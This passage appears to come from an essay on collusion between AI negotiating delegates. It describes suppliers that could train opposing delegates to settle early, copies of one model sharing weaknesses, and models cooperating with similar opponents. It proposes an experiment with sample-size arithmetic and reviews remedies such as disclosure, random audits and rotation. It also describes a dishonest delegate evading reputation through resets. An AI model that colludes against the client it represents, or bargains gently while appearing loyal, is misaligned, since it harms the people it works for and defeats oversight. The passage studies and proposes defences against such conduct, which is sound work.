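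Opposing AI delegates often share a supplier without anyone arranging it, but the supplier has a reason to push them toward settling only if its income depends on the deal. A company that charges every client a monthly subscription earns the same whatever price Ann and Bill agree on. If it instead takes 1% of completed sales, it earns $3,000 when Ann sells Bill her house for $300,000 and nothing if the talks fail, while another $10,000 for Ann earns it only $100 more. It would want both delegates to settle, much as a real estate agent who represents both sides does.

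Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that a company could "backdoor collusion" by selling agents that are good at keeping prices high. In their example, the firms that buy the agents profit at their customers' expense. A company that supplies delegates to both Ann and Bill could instead harm its own users. It could train both delegates to settle early, without needing them to trade favours or even recognise each other. It might also hold Ann's minimum and Bill's maximum on the same computers.

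A shared supplier could also help the clients by making both delegates exchange honest information and avoid wasting money on pointless fights. To see whether the help outweighs the harm, a researcher could replace Bill's delegate with an equally skilled one from another company and compare what both clients get. A researcher could also study what happens when the shared supplier switches from charging a percentage of sales to charging a subscription. If its delegates become less eager to settle, the supplier's financial interest probably affected the bargaining.

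### Going rates without meetings

Of all the mechanisms, shared habits need the least deliberate design to carry over to AI delegates. Lawyers learn the going rate for a burglary, meaning the usual sentence in a plea deal, by working in the same courthouse for years. Copies of one model have the same habits from the start, even if they never exchange a message, and models from different companies may share habits because they were trained on much of the same text.

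Suppose a popular delegate drops the asking price by 2% whenever a buyer complains about the roof. If 10,000 sellers use it, they all share the same weakness. Human agents would make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out. Hadfield and Koh warn that errors by copies of the same agent may not average out.

Copied habits could also be harder to notice than human ones. Researchers can compare sentences for burglary in neighboring counties, but if nearly everyone uses the same model, they may have nothing to compare it with. One sign of copied habits would be delegates without memory repeatedly settling at the same figure in cases that ought to differ, such as a minor neck injury and a permanent one. Another would be a jump in settlements on the day the developer updated the model.

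Kundu and colleagues show that similarity can also lead to cooperation without any meeting. They had nine models play a single round of a prisoner's dilemma and told each how similar its opponent was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of the change had occurred by 60–80%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly presented cooperation as the best choice for themselves, because a similar opponent would probably make the same choice and each player does better when both cooperate than when both defect.

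This could help Able and Baker. Two delegates that reasoned this way would both reveal their information and get their clients $50 each instead of $35, without the reputation that human lawyers need. But if the delegates represented two shops, the same reasoning could keep prices high for customers. It would help Ann and Bill less, because once they agree to trade, any price change that helps one hurts the other, so copies can't get both of them a better deal by bargaining less hard.

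The result also varies widely between models. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when told that its opponent was 80% similar, but never when told it was 100% similar. Claude and Gemini responded even to scores that were random noise. Kundu and colleagues collected only ten answers for each score, so the percentages are rough.

### A test of memory

A researcher could adapt the studies of familiar real estate agents to AI delegates by deciding at random who remembers whom:

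1. Invent several hundred sales, each with a different seller and buyer. Give every seller a lowest acceptable price and every buyer a highest one, and record an independent valuation.
2. For each of these sales, first have two delegates complete ten earlier sales with each other for other clients, and keep the record.
3. Before the eleventh sale, show both delegates the record. Choose at random whether it identifies the delegate on the other side as the partner in those ten sales or as a stranger.
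4. Compare the prices in the eleventh sale, as a percentage of the valuation, and work out how much each client gained.

Every delegate reads about ten sales, so both groups know the same amount about the market. If one group had no record, the researcher couldn't tell whether a price changed because of the relationship or because the delegates knew more about prices.

The number of sales needed depends on how much prices vary. Suppose that they have a standard deviation of 10% of the valuation, and the researcher wants to detect a difference of 2%, or $6,000 on a $300,000 house. By the usual standards, the test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The matching values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. The number of sales in each group is then

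n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 / 2)² = 2 × 7.84 × 25 = 392

So the test would need about 390 measured sales in each group, or about 780 in all. Ten other sales would precede each measured one, and the delegates would complete roughly 8,600 in total. Detecting a 1% difference, half as large, would take four times as many, because the number of sales needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

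Running each sale twice, once with a remembered partner and once with a stranger, would help. If the two prices had a correlation of 0.8, about 80 sales would be enough. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* similarly replays each situation with the same seven tactics by the other side. Four of the tactics change only the other side's wording, which makes the effect of wording easier to isolate.

Reusing an earlier record would increase the number of sales the test needs. If a researcher used each record for ten measured sales, and the prices of those ten sales had a correlation of 0.1, the test would need about 745 sales in each group instead of 392.

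A lower price between remembered partners would not by itself prove collusion. Ann might be getting something in return, such as a better chance that the sale goes through, so the researcher should also count failed sales and the cost of the negotiation. Telling half of the delegates that they will never meet again would also help show why they concede. Those conceding to earn a later favour should then concede less, while those copying what they had read in the record would probably keep conceding.

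An unchanged average price wouldn't rule out collusion, since favours to buyers and favours to sellers could cancel out. The researcher should therefore continue the test over several sales and check whether a concession by one delegate predicts a concession by the other. The messages alone could mislead, because Nakamura and colleagues found that agents often planned in their messages to collude but then didn't carry out the plan.

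Even if the test found no difference between the groups, it could miss small losses, because with 392 sales in each group the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. It also couldn't detect an effect on going rates, since a shared habit would lower the price in both groups equally. Somebody would have to repeat the test whenever a major new model came out.

### Human remedies and their AI versions

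*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) divides the measures people use against collusion into five groups: sanctions, rewards for informers, monitoring, market design and governance. It suggests AI versions of each but does not test them. Most of its human examples are cartels, such as truck makers that fixed prices at their customers' expense. Colluding delegates cheat their own clients, so the suggestions need some adapting.

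Disclosure seems to have worked fairly well in Hawaii, where most of the price discount in sales with one firm representing both buyer and seller disappeared after the law changed. With AI delegates, Ann would be told which company built both delegates and whether it earns more if she accepts. Idowu and colleagues also want companies to keep records of messages, offers and everything a delegate reads from or writes to its memory.

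But this information may do harm if the delegates also receive it. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, groups of 9 to 25 agents had to agree on a leader or on whom to remove. When they could see labels naming each other's model family, they split into factions along those labels in all 24 experiments, compared with none of the 12 experiments without labels. They followed the labels even when the researchers had shuffled them among the models. Groups with labels succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 96% for groups without them. These agents shared one goal and had no clients, but the result suggests telling Ann and Bill, but not the delegates, who made the delegates.

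For AI delegates, rules about pay become rules about training. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica, Guo and Lerman in which pricing programs lost points for charging more than the market average, and a large enough penalty almost eliminated collusion. A similar penalty could backfire with delegates. If a developer penalised them for selling below the average price, they might learn to ask for the average, even for an unusual client. Rewarding delegates for the client's own gain avoids this, but to measure that gain the developer needs to know what the client would have accepted.

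Training for loyalty has shown some promise. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that a small model trained to protect its client's interests beat an earlier model twice its size on Li and Shi's loyalty test. However, the paper treats loyalty mainly as a matter of controlling information, and a delegate can keep all of Ann's secrets and still bargain gently. With Li and Shi's own remedies, versions that leaked less also tended to refuse more of the client's reasonable requests.

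Rules about training don't remove a company's financial interest in the deals its delegates negotiate. A company paid for each completed sale has a reason to want fast settlements, so a marketplace or regulator might prefer a subscription. But a subscription also gives the company a reason to cut negotiations short, because it saves money when its delegates stop early.

Outside approval can start with the client. SovereignNegotiation-Bench gives delegates two limits, one for what they may accept alone and another for what needs the client's consent. These limits would stop a delegate from selling Ann's house for $280,000 without asking her. But, as with a human agent, they wouldn't help much if the delegate told her that $291,000 was an excellent offer.

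An independent auditor could replay a sale between delegates that don't recognise each other, whereas a judge who reviews a class settlement has to guess what harder bargaining would have produced. Idowu and colleagues suggest checking some deals at random and replaying them under different conditions, for example with less communication between the agents. They also think the people who tune the agents shouldn't control the system that looks for collusion. Replaying 1% of 100,000 sales would give 1,000 comparisons, more than enough to detect an average loss of 2%. But the auditor would need access to both delegates, and Bill's may belong to a company that doesn't want to share it.

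Rotating AI delegates is much easier than rotating people in a courthouse. A marketplace can clear delegates' memories, change their names or give them a new counterpart for every deal. This should reduce the trading of favours, but it would not change shared habits if the new counterpart were another copy of the same model. To address shared habits, Idowu and colleagues recommend mixing models from different developers, citing a study by Keppo and colleagues in which a larger and more varied group of agents colluded less.

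Rotation also has drawbacks. Lawyers in Pennsylvania who knew each other finished their cases sooner, and a delegate with no memory can't learn which counterparts keep their agreements. Easy resets let a dishonest delegate return under a new name, a problem that Idowu and colleagues consider unsolved. A marketplace could compromise by letting delegates see whether a counterpart had honoured its past agreements, but not how much it had conceded to reach them.
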